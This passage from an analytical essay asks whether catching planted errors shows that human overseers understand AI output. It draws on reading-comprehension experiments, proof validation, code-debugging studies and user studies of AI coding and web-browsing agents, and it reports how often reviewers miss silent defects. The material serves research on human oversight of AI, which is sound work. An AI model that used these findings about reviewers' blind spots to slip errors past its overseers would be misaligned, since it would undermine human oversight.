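The statistician went through all three steps when she compared the two-to-one split with the group sizes. The cardiologist could have made the same prediction, but he never compared it with what was on the page.

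The prediction here is about the trial, whereas "predicting" in the list of six abilities means anticipating what an AI system will output. A prediction about the trial can also be vague. A reader who expects the drug to cut heart attacks by somewhere between a tenth and a half will reject a claim that it doubled them. She won't notice if the page says 30% when the true reduction is 40%, because 30% is within her range. Catching an error only requires ruling something out, so people can do it without knowing the right answer.

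The prediction also has to come from a source that doesn't contain the error. Suppose the AI system had swapped the group sizes, recalculated the percentages and changed "in favour of the drug" to "in favour of placebo". Everything on the page would be consistent. The statistician couldn't work out from her understanding of trials how many people were in each group of this one, so she would need to check the protocol. Similarly, a committee member who learned everything she knows about the trial from the AI system might explain it fluently and answer questions about similar cases, but her predictions would contain the system's mistakes.

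The comparison in the third step is less voluntary than it sounds. If Sperber and colleagues are right, some comparisons happen as a by-product of understanding a message, but they involve only the beliefs a reader needs in order to see its point. The cardiologist wants to know whether the drug works, and once he has read "15%" and "25%", the group sizes add nothing to his answer. If the summary had concluded that the drug did harm, it would have clashed with what he expected, and he might well have paused. On this theory, readers should be worst at noticing errors that leave the main message intact, which fits experiments in which people follow a text but miss contradictions in it.

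A mismatch also has to lead the reader to doubt the page. The cardiologist might vaguely remember that more people got the drug, see 400 next to "placebo", and decide that he misremembered. He has noticed the difference but corrected the wrong thing. The better the AI system's reputation, the more natural this mistake becomes.

If readers catch errors only in this way, the detection rate h can be broken into factors:

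h = u·c·b

Here u is the share of errors for which the reader has a usable prediction, c is the share of those where she compares it with the page, and b is the share of the resulting mismatches that she blames on the page. In an invented example, two readers always blame the page, so b is 1. The first has u = 0.9 and c = 0.4, and the second has u = 0.4 and c = 0.9. Both catch 36% of errors, so they score the same on a planted-error test, although the first needs shorter sessions and the second needs to learn the subject. An examiner could distinguish them by telling both that a particular line contains a mistake and asking what it is. That pushes c close to 1, and their scores should move towards 90% and 40%.

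### What follows for the claims about oversight

For the necessity claim, the three steps let examiners distinguish a lack of capacity from a lapse in performance. If a reader has the protocol, half an hour and a warning that the page contains a mistake, and she still misses one that isn't obscure, the most likely explanation is that she doesn't understand the trial well enough. Examiners can't conclude this if she misses it at the end of a long afternoon, because she may have failed at the comparison rather than the prediction. Planted errors can therefore test either understanding or working habits, both of which the hospital has reason to care about, but the two tests need different conditions.

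The accountant caught the error with a prediction that rested only on percentages. Catching an error shows that a reader understands what her prediction rested on, but that may be a small part of the subject, so it isn't sufficient to show that she understands the whole. Software that checks the steps of a proof catches errors with no understanding at all. Harder planted errors require predictions about more of the trial, but ruling out a claim is still easier than replacing it.

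Of the three answers, the view that noticing mistakes is a result of understanding fits these cases best, provided we add that noticing them also depends on vigilance. We can still call noticing mistakes part of understanding, as Speith and colleagues do, but then we must accept that a person can have this part and little of the rest.

### Trust without understanding

All this assumes that somebody ought to check what the AI system says. On another view, a system's reliability can justify people in trusting it even if they don't understand it. Durán and Formanek (2018) defended a view of this kind, and *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) discusses a later version by Durán and Karin Jongsma, called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor can be vigilant about the source of a recommendation without checking its content, and may trust a chemotherapy dose that an AI system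 recommends if the system reliably gets doses right.

Durán judges a system's reliability by formal methods, expert competence and the research culture around it, as well as by test scores. A program that scores criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable even if it did well on a test, because experts know that the shape of a face is no reliable sign of crime. Alex London reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. Doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work, and a hospital that prefers an explainable system to a more accurate one may leave patients undiagnosed.

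Buijsman argues that even if outcomes are what count, as reliabilists hold, the AI system's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because people usually decide what to do with its output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI system that was 86% accurate, since they kept their original answer in 72% of disagreements with it. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 recruiters, those with a more accurate assistant put in less effort and did worse than those with a less accurate one.

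He also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes after a decision. Someone who accepts all the facts behind a decision may still object to the reasoning, but she needs to know what the reasoning was. Developers can also target their repairs better when they know why a system failed. In the earlier calculation, explanations could raise the repair rate as well as the detection rate.

The reliabilist's best reply uses the same hotel reviews. Had the participants adopted the AI system's answers, they would have been right about 86% of the time. They did worse by relying on their own judgment, so perhaps people should defer to the system. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite all the problems he describes, the argument from outcomes doesn't count against using it. And most experiments with current explanation methods show little or no improvement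 in people's decisions. He answers that participants in these experiments didn't get better at predicting the system either, so the explanations had failed to produce understanding and the results are little evidence of what understanding would do. That is fair, but it also removes most of the evidence that could have supported him, leaving a handful of studies and the general point that people would hardly bother explaining important decisions to each other if it didn't help.

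One of those studies suggests his best reply. Participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it just as much when its accuracy dropped. Reliability describes how a system has performed under certain conditions, and an overseer who never looks at the content of its answers may be slow to notice that those conditions have changed.

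A further difficulty for the reliabilist is that somebody has to establish the reliability. Doctors can do this for chemotherapy by following up patients, but for summaries of trials, someone has to compare a sample of pages with the trials themselves and count the errors. Reliability can spare most readers the work of checking, which is a real gain where readers would make more pages worse than better. But it still depends on a few people who can tell a good page from a bad one, and the hospital should want to know how good they are at it.

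Buijsman's own solution is to give the AI system a job that doesn't reduce people to checking its outputs. In one of his examples, a radiologist and an AI system screen the same mammograms separately, and a patient has further tests if either flags something. The radiologist judges each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result, and the comparison is built into the procedure, so nobody has to remember to make it. In another example, an AI system suggests diagnoses to consider and tests to run for patients who may have sepsis, and doctors decide from test results they know how to read.

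People in these roles need to understand their subject, but planting errors in AI output would be a poor way to test them, because judging AI output is no longer their main task. The approach works when making an independent judgement takes little work. A radiologist can reread a scan in minutes, but producing a second, independent version of a long program or a proof may take as much work as the first, and people often use AI systems to avoid that work.

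## Experiments on readers of texts, proofs and code

When a second, independent version of a program or proof would take too much work, someone has to judge the first version by reading it. Psychologists and education researchers have studied this kind of reading for decades, mostly without AI in mind, by giving people texts that contain errors. Their experiments bear on the objection to planted-error tests that people can understand a text and still miss an error in it. If this happens often, a low score is poor evidence that the reader doesn't understand.

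### Contradictions that readers pass over

By the 1970s, reading researchers were planting errors in texts to study comprehension monitoring, which is how well readers keep track of whether they understand. They reasoned that someone who is following a text should notice a sentence that contradicts the rest of it.

Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave elementary school children essays that contradicted themselves. Even 12-year-olds judged a sizable share of these essays comprehensible, although the contradictions seemed obvious. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than ones they had to infer. They missed contradictions even though they remembered the relevant information well when asked, were capable of the reasoning, and weren't generally reluctant to question the experimenter.

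In follow-up studies, Markman had children repeat the sentences, so that they would have both halves of the contradiction in mind at once, and warned them that there was a problem. She concluded that readers who notice an inconsistency have stored the information, drawn the relevant inferences, recalled the two statements and compared them. Third to sixth graders can do all this but don't do it spontaneously. In the formula h = u·c·b, the children mostly fell short on c, the comparison.

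This supports the objection, but the children had only shown that they remembered an essay and could reason about it a little. Someone could do that without being able to explain the subject or apply it to a new case.

College students also miss many flaws in what they read. Baker (1979), in *Comprehension monitoring*, studied how readers cope with confusing passages. Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, describe an experiment in which Baker gave college students six passages, each containing an unsuitable connecting word, an ambiguous reference or an inconsistent fact. The students, who didn't know about the flaws, read the passages carefully to prepare for questions. Baker then told them that the passages contained confusing sections and asked them to find these, rereading if necessary. They correctly identified only 38%.

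The students' recall of the passages and their comments on how they had read them suggest that this result is less bad than it looks. Some had made an inference that removed the confusion, or had taken the text to mean something other than what Baker intended. Others had reread the passage or looked ahead, or had decided that the problem was too trivial to bother with. Many of these students were monitoring their understanding and had dealt with the flaw without classing it as one.

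Baker and Anderson wanted to see this happen during reading, so they showed 90 undergraduates history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and recorded how long each sentence stayed on the screen and how often the student went back to it. Each student read one passage with a contradiction in its main point, one with a contradiction in a detail and one with none. In one paragraph with a contradictory main point, the opening sentence said that an economy was poor, but the rest described successful industries and flourishing agriculture. In the version with a contradictory detail, the government owned the textile industry, although the previous sentence said that all industries were privately owned.

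The students spent longer on the contradictory sentences and went back to them more often, but they varied greatly in whether they later identified the contradictions. A reader can slow down at an error, feel that something is odd, and still not report it.

Baker and Anderson also warned half the students that some paragraphs contained contradictions and told them to look for these. The warning made no difference to how long they read, how often they looked back or how many contradictions they noticed. Baker and Anderson suggest that all the students were already reading carefully because they expected questions. That is plausible, and if so, the result may not apply to a committee member reading his eleventh document of the afternoon, who could benefit more from a warning.

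### The teacher in the church

Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, tried to help poor readers catch errors and came to doubt the error detection method. They suspected that poor readers miss errors because they approach a passage with the wrong background expectations, in which case getting a child to think about the right setting beforehand should help.

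The experiment included 20 sixth graders, nine of whom scored above the national median on a reading test and eleven below it. Each child first showed they could read all the words in the passages. Two passages were about a circus and two about a church, and each had ten sentences. They were deliberately vague, with only the sixth sentence naming the setting, and the eighth sentence didn't belong. In one church passage, the narrator describes a quiet crowd listening to a man at the front, and then says, "When the batter hit a homerun, we all cheered."

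Each child came to two sessions a week apart. In one session, the child looked at a picture of two children approaching a church or a circus and said what the two might see inside. The other session had no such preparation. The experimenters asked the children to act as consultants and judge whether stories by other sixth graders were understandable. A child read each story silently twice and then answered up to ten questions, which started with "Any comments?" and later included "Are there any sentences that don't fit?" The score was 1 if the child commented on the anomaly while reading, the question's number if the child mentioned it after a question, and 12 if the child never mentioned it.

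Five of the nine skilled readers (56%) and two of the eleven less skilled readers (18%) mentioned all four anomalies. The skilled readers did significantly better, and both groups did better in the second session. The preparation had no significant effect overall.

The success rate is higher if we count readings instead of children. The 20 children read four passages each, and they mentioned the anomaly in 64 of the 80 readings, or 80%. They did so while reading in 33 cases and only after a question in the other 31. These figures are consistent with the first ones, since a reader who catches each error with a probability of 80% catches all four only 41% of the time. An organisation that plants errors should therefore be careful about setting the pass mark at catching everything, because even a good reader will often miss an error, more so in a longer test.

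Every passage contained an anomaly, so the experiment couldn't measure the false alarm rate. Most of the children criticised something about the stories, but we don't know how many would have objected to a sentence that was fine.

A passage about a church accounted for many of the missed anomalies. Its odd sentence was "The teacher said it was time for us to put the toys away." Some children apparently assumed that the teacher was at Sunday school, which made the sentence fit. Without this passage, 88% of the skilled readers and 45% of the less skilled ones mentioned every anomaly.

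Imagining a church beforehand made children worse at noticing the problem in this passage. The average score, where higher is worse, rose from 4.8 to 11.6 among less skilled readers, almost none of whom mentioned the problem after this preparation. Among skilled readers it rose from 4 to 7.3. Winograd and Johnston suggest that better-prepared readers could more easily fit the ambiguous sentence into the passage. That is roughly how they had hoped preparation would help understanding, even though it made the scores worse.

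It seems wrong to call these children's silence a failure, since they used what they knew about churches to make sense of the text. The examiners made the mistake by planting an error that a reasonable assumption could remove. But the same habit can be dangerous for an overseer. Suppose an AI summary says that patients took the heart drug for two years, when the trial lasted only one. A committee member who knows that trials often follow patients after treatment might assume that the second year was a follow-up period, and read on. Her assumption is as sensible as the children's assumption about a Sunday school, but it hides a real error. Someone who knew less about trials might have asked about the second year, having no explanation for it.

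So readers must be able to supply a missing fact and to tell when they shouldn't. In *Individual Differences in College Students' Processing of Apparently Contradictory Text*, DeWyngaert, Baker and colleagues (2020) included passages that only seemed to contradict themselves. Students who responded to these more slowly were more likely to recognise that the contradiction could be resolved, and they scored higher on a scale of cognitive flexibility. The researchers conclude that drawing inferences is a critical part of monitoring comprehension. This suggests that a planted-error test should include some sound items that look wrong at first. Otherwise a reader who objects to anything unusual will do as well as one who can tell an error from an unexplained fact.

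### Why readers stay silent

Winograd and Johnston raised five concerns about the method. The most serious is that we can't tell why a reader said nothing. They list twelve possible reasons besides poor monitoring, some of them from Markman and Baker. The table uses the same formula as before to sort these reasons by the step at which the reader fails. The sorting is not theirs, and some reasons could go in more than one row.

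| Where it goes wrong | Possible reasons for silence |
|---|---|
| No usable prediction (u) | Lacks background knowledge; can't draw the necessary inference |
| No comparison (c) | Has forgotten the earlier statement; doesn't think texts contain errors; trusts writers to be truthful and clear; is used to reading unbelievable things |
| Doesn't blame the page (b) | Makes an inference that resolves the problem; fills in from prior knowledge; gives the text another meaning; expects a later sentence to explain it |
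| Notices but doesn't say so | Takes it for a slip and ignores it; hesitates to criticise the experimenter |

Only the first row describes a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. The table doesn't show how common each cause is, so ignorance may still be a frequent one. But because other causes are possible, an examiner needs more evidence than a low score to conclude that the reader doesn't understand.

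The last row is a bigger problem for reading researchers than for people who test overseers. A researcher wants to know what happened in the reader's mind, so a reader who noticed the error but kept quiet misleads her. A hospital mainly wants to know whether the error would have reached patients, and it would have whether the reader missed it or kept quiet. Winograd and Johnston think the method works best for assessing whether readers can openly report the effects of errors, which is close to what the hospital needs. To improve people's scores, though, the hospital still has to know why they stay silent, because a course in statistics won't help someone who assumes that official documents are correct.

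They also worry that readers and experimenters may have different standards. Some of Baker's students were reading for the main ideas and felt, correctly by that standard, that they had understood the passage even if one sentence conflicted with the rest. The committee has the same problem with the swapped group sizes, which matter far more for some purposes than for others. An examiner who doesn't tell readers what they are reading for may be measuring their guesses about the purpose.

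The kind, size and position of the errors also matter, and they are hard to control. Winograd and Johnston list kinds of error ranging from omissions and disorganised passages to spelling mistakes. They cite Baker's finding that readers noticed the same errors more often when they were high in a text's structure than lower down. This fits the theory of epistemic vigilance, which predicts that readers will be worst at noticing errors that leave the main message intact. Winograd and Johnston also cite work by Danks and colleagues, in which errors that broke the rules of both grammar and meaning disrupted reading aloud sooner than logical inconsistencies did.

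The remaining two concerns are about asking people questions. First, a question can change how the reader thinks about the text. When the experimenters asked whether any sentences didn't fit, they got five more mentions of the anomaly from the 21 readings in which the child had not yet mentioned it. Those children may have noticed it earlier, or the question may have prompted them to look for it. Second, people's reports of their own thinking are unreliable. A later review (Baker 1989) found that adults are remarkably bad at judging how well they have understood a text.

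Winograd and Johnston recommend keeping planted errors but using them alongside other tasks, including some that don't depend on what readers say about themselves. Marie Clay, for example, counted how often young children corrected their own mistakes while reading aloud. In the first three years of school, this was more closely related to their reading achievement than their intelligence or their reading readiness scores were. Here the errors are the child's own, and noticing them does seem to go along with learning to read well.

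### Knowing it was Noah

Adults also miss errors that contradict what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark. *From Words to Meaning* (Erickson and Mattson, 1981) described this effect, which psychologists now call the Moses illusion.

The Moses illusion is probably the clearest example of knowledge without vigilance, since the people who answer wrongly know that Noah, not Moses, took the animals onto the ark. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, and a question about Nixon's ark would fool hardly anyone, so people seem to compare what they read with what they know only closely enough to see that it roughly fits. If AI systems tend to make plausible mistakes, such as naming a similar drug from the same class, knowledgeable readers may often miss them in the same way.

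However, the question about the ark is a trick question about a single fact. *Domain-General Conflict Monitoring Predicts Neural and Behavioral Indices of Linguistic Error Processing* (Brothers, Zeitlin and colleagues, 2021) directly examines whether people who notice more errors also understand more in general. In the study, 77 adults aged 18 to 35 read three-sentence stories and said whether each made sense. In one, lifeguards hear of sharks near the beach and want to prevent incidents, so they caution "the trainees" or, in the faulty version, "the drawer". Participants correctly rejected 90% of the faulty stories and wrongly rejected 13% of the sound ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured as d′, varied widely, from 1.0 to 4.7.

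The same people also took tests of vocabulary and reading experience, working memory, processing speed and reading comprehension. Two other tasks measured conflict monitoring, the ability to notice and respond to a clash between what one sees and what the task requires. In one, participants named the colour a word was printed in when the word meant a different colour.

People with better conflict monitoring were better at telling faulty stories from sound ones. Verbal knowledge, working memory and speed made no significant additional difference. In reading comprehension, however, verbal knowledge accounted for about 20% of the differences between people, working memory for 16% and conflict monitoring for only 4%. Error detection explained part of this small effect of conflict monitoring, so Brothers and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at noticing conflicts understand less because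 they fail to notice when they have misread something.

This is the best support so far for treating error detection and understanding as different but connected. The abilities that best predicted understanding did little to predict who caught errors. But the study is correlational. Detecting its errors also took only knowledge that every participant had, such as that a drawer can't be cautioned, so differences in knowledge couldn't affect the scores. Brothers and colleagues make a similar point about second-language readers, who may lack the knowledge needed to detect anomalies, and whose scores in earlier studies did depend on proficiency.

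A planted-error test therefore mostly measures whether people are checking when the errors are easy and the readers are experts, but mostly measures what people know when the errors are hard and the readers have very different backgrounds. Silent defects in AI-written work are hard to catch almost by definition, so knowledge should matter more for catching them than it did for the lifeguards and the drawer.

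Brothers and colleagues also measured an electrical brain response that appears roughly 600 to 1,000 milliseconds after a word that readers consciously recognise as an error. It was largest in people with middling conflict monitoring and smaller in both the worst and the best. They suggest that the worst missed more of the errors and the best dealt with them efficiently. If something like this holds for rereading and hesitation, an employer can't safely measure vigilance by how much effort a reviewer appears to spend, because a reviewer who finishes quickly could be very good or not checking at all.

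### Checking a proof and understanding it

In ordinary prose, it can be unclear whether something is an error. Proofs look like a better case, because a proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't. Mathematics educators distinguish validating a proof (deciding whether it establishes the theorem) from comprehending it (understanding how it works).

They have developed separate tests for the two. *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, 2012) proposes seven kinds of question. Three are about particular parts of the proof, such as what a term means, what role a statement plays in the argument, and why a certain claim follows. For the other four, students summarise the whole proof, break it into components, use its method elsewhere, or illustrate it with an example. None of the questions is simply whether the proof is correct.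 The list is close to the abilities Hills uses to define understanding why.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, studied the other activity. They asked eight undergraduates to judge four arguments by students, all meant to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. One of the four proved the converse. An argument of that kind goes like this:

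1. Let n be a multiple of 3, so n = 3k for some whole number k.
2. Then n² = 9k² = 3(3k²).
3. So n² is a multiple of 3.

Every line of the argument is true. A reader could explain why 9k² is a multiple of 3, and could try n = 6 and get 36. But the argument begins with what it is supposed to prove. It shows that the square of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 3, but it doesn't rule out other numbers having such squares.

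The undergraduates at first did about as well as they would have by guessing, and they tended to focus on surface features of the arguments. Their judgments improved considerably as the interviewers got them to reconsider, even though nobody taught them anything in between. This suggests that they were able to find some of the errors they had missed. The evidence is limited to eight students, but it resembles what Markman found in children.

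In the case of the converse, the students failed to understand the argument as a whole, as well as to validate it. Someone who understood it would know what it assumes and what it concludes, and one of the seven kinds of comprehension question covers this. So a good comprehension test might have caught the problem too. The two tests seem more likely to give different results when the comprehension questions are about individual lines, or when the reader could answer them but doesn't think to ask them.

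Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged purported proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features than the mathematicians did. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were trying to work out the unstated reason one line follows from another. This looks like the comparison that the children Markman studied didn't make, and it takes both knowledge and the habit of looking for reasons.

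Inglis and Alcock also found that mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether even a short argument is valid, which is a problem for using proofs as a clean test. Most proofs leave out steps that an expert fills in. Whether an omission is acceptable or a fatal gap depends partly on what readers can fairly be expected to supply, as it did with the Sunday school. If an AI system writes a proof with a missing step, a specialist may supply it so easily that she doesn't notice it was missing. That does no harm if the step is valid, but she may have checked her own reasoning instead of the system's.

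None of these three studies gave the same readers both kinds of test, so we can't learn from them how well a person's score on one predicts their score on the other. But they show why a university might want to use both tests. A student could pass the comprehension questions on a correct proof by learning it well, and then accept an incorrect proof because she has never had to ask whether a proof works.

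### Finding bugs

Software researchers often do the opposite and use bug-finding to measure comprehension. Dror Feitelson, who has written about designing experiments on code comprehension, discusses it as one of several possible tasks and warns that the choice of task affects what an experiment measures. A programmer can spot a bug like a misspelled variable name without knowing what the program is for, but she has to know its purpose to notice that it sorts patients by date of admission when it should use date of birth.

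Errors are often easier to confirm in code than in stories or proofs, because people can run the code. This makes bugs convenient for examiners. But programmers at work can also find many errors by running tests, so an exam that only allows reading may underestimate their ability.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured both understanding and bug-finding in a randomised experiment on what people learn while using AI. They recruited 52 developers who had at least a year's experience with Python and had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at overlapping times. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its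 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered concepts, code reading and debugging.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and where Shen was a research fellow, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the score without AI may be nearer the 65% shown in Anthropic's chart. The gap is large either way, and statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant.

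The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not preregistered this breakdown, so the pattern is exploratory. Their explanation is that developers in both groups read plenty of code, but those without AI ran into more errors (a median of three against one) and had to fix them themselves. Many of these errors came from misusing Trio, and the quiz tested the same concepts.

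They care about debugging because of its role in oversight. In high-stakes uses, they argue, people may test and correct AI-written code before anyone relies on it, but this makes the software safer only if those people can understand code and identify errors. They define debugging as the ability to identify and diagnose errors, and call it crucial for detecting when AI-generated code is incorrect and understanding why it fails. If developers learn to program by delegating to AI, companies may end up with supervisors who can't check the AI's code.

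However, Shen and Tamkin don't claim that only catching errors matters. They consider code reading important for verifying code before deployment, and conceptual understanding critical for judging whether the code uses a library as its designers intended. They didn't test code writing, partly because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search. Of the skills they tested, debugging is closest to error detection, but it also includes diagnosing the errors.

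Their debugging questions also test something different from the planted errors in the reading experiments. One participant called them "bug-finding questions", and someone asked to find a bug already knows there is one. The questions therefore mostly measure whether a developer knows enough to recognise the problem, and a developer with full marks could still approve a faulty program after a quick skim. The experiment is good evidence that using AI can weaken the knowledge needed to detect errors, but it provides almost no evidence about vigilance.

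Shen and Tamkin don't report the correlation between individual developers' debugging and conceptual scores, which would help most here. They give each group's average for each type of question. These averages would look the same whether AI use lowered both scores because they depend on the same understanding, or because debugging and conceptual knowledge are separate and people learn both by struggling with a task.

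Even a high correlation in this experiment would be hard to interpret. When developing the quiz, Shen and Tamkin made sure every question correlated sufficiently with the overall score. This is normal practice and makes a quiz more reliable, but it tends to remove questions that measure something the others don't. If some good bug-finders were weak on concepts, this quiz would be less likely to reveal them. The quiz also had 14 questions split across three types, so each person's score on one type would be rather noisy.

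Shen and Tamkin noticed in the screen recordings that participants' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Four participants who kept asking it to debug or verify their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked follow-up questions until they understood it averaged 86%, while four who had it write the code and asked no follow-up questions averaged 39%. A manager who saw only the finished programs could hardly have told these last two groups apart. But the two groups had six people in total, and those who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

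The study took about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap lasts. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code with less human participation to affect learning more, but they didn't test any.

A study that settled how understanding code relates to finding bugs in it would need to give the same developers questions about concepts, code they know contains a bug, and code that may or may not contain one. If scores on the first two were correlated, bug-finding would be a reasonable measure of understanding. The difference between scores on the last two would show how much worse each developer does when she isn't told there is a bug.

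## Experiments with planted errors in AI work

*Looks Fine to Me* covers one part of that design, because its participants received code that might or might not contain a bug. All 36 knew at least basic Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each used an AI coding agent to complete six short programming tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or working out what each member owed.

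For each task, participants read a list of requirements, asked the agent to write the code and ran a set of supplied checks. They could also read and edit the code, test it on their own examples, or question the agent. They submitted the code once the checks passed and they were satisfied with it. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

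The researchers decided in advance what code the agent would deliver for each of the six tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a blatant fault that made the checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect: the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants received one task of each type in a first round, saw how their three solutions had done, and then received the other three tasks in a second round.

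In the billing task, for example, the agent had to total each member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The version with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily spotted the obvious errors, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers have a result (39%). They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%).

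### Where the checking stopped

The researchers reviewed the recordings of all 71 tasks to see how far each participant got. The table gives the number of tasks that reached each stage.

| Stage | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
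| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

One more defect in each round got fixed by another route, which brings the totals to 10 and 18.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking of the code. But in 23 of these they checked in a generic way, for instance by rerunning the example or by asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look at. Most of the defects that got through were in these 23 tasks. In five more tasks, participants tested for a plausible but unrelated problem. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In four tasks, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

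We can roughly estimate the detection and repair rates in the earlier formula from these counts. If we count the two fixes by other routes as noticed, participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and fixed 28 of those 32 (88%). Because the repair rate is so much higher than the detection rate, the argument that overseers need to catch mistakes is nearly right here.

Understanding may still have mattered. To get past generic checking, a participant had to think of something that could go wrong and design a test for it. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, so she tested it and the program failed. Another said he had understood the expected output but not all of the code, and had accepted the code when the tests passed. The first participant seems to have had the advantage of understanding the requirement better, and she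 could use that understanding without reading the program.

It is harder to tell why the five participants overlooked the evidence on their own screens. They may have had no clear idea what the right output was, which would be a gap in understanding. Or they may have glanced at the output, seen something that looked like a result, and moved on.

### Skill, confidence and suspicion

If catching errors tracks understanding, better programmers should catch more of them, and they did. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The correlation between programming skill and defects fixed was moderate (0.34) and statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

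This is the study's most direct support for using planted errors to measure understanding, but it has limits. Participants rated their own skill, and the figures for the beginners and the advanced programmers each rest on about a dozen tasks. Skill in Python is also only a stand-in for understanding the particular program. Even the advanced group missed three in seven defects.

In the second round, the participants' success rate rose by 24 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between beginners and intermediate programmers, even though they knew about as much Python as they had an hour earlier. They chose better tests, and they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 cases in which they had exposed it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. In both rounds, about 92% did something beyond running the supplied checks.

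One participant said he had failed a task he thought he had done well, suspected "a trap in the questions", and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that practice may also explain some of the improvement. But at least some of the people who missed the defect in the first round must have been able to find it, as the objection about vigilance predicts. An organisation's second planted-error test therefore measures something different from its first, because by then everybody is looking for traps.

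The suspicion may not last. In preliminary interviews with 12 other people, one said that an AI system's citation of an article that didn't exist had "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether a visible failure has that effect. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a blatant fault, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer's score depends partly on what she read in the few minutes before the planted error.

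Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they succeeded. They rated it from 1 to 5 after each task, and they chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed or failed to fix a silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. Seeing their results between the rounds barely lowered their confidence.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they succeeded. People who generally gave themselves high ratings had not necessarily checked more than those who gave themselves low ones. So reviewers might be able to tell when they are being less careful than usual, but employers can't use these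 ratings to find out which reviewers are careless.

Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, and typed for a smaller share of that time. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but found no reliable sign in them of who was checking well.

Each participant met only two silent defects, so scores could only be 0, 1 or 2. Going by the totals, six people fixed both, sixteen fixed one and fourteen fixed neither. If all 36 had had the same 39% chance of fixing each defect, we would expect about six, seventeen and thirteen. The differences between skill levels suggest that their chances weren't equal. But a score on two planted errors gives almost no information about an individual's ability, and a hospital that wanted to rank its committee members would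 need to test them on many more errors.

### Checking an agent that browses the web

People can run a program to see whether it works, but when an agent searches the web for an answer, the overseer has only the answer and a record of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people can check such a record. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They planted no errors, because the agent made enough mistakes on its own.

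In the first study, participants used the agent for several jobs at once, including working out how much a family with two small children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it went four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth pass and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Noticing the estimate didn't give them the missing price, whereas in the programming study an agent could rewrite the code once somebody saw what was wrong with it.

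Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. In the terms used in studies of children reading faulty stories, he noticed the problem but didn't act on it.

The participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried summarising it as a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Each participant judged nine finished answers, three with each type of summary, and two of every three were wrong.

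| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

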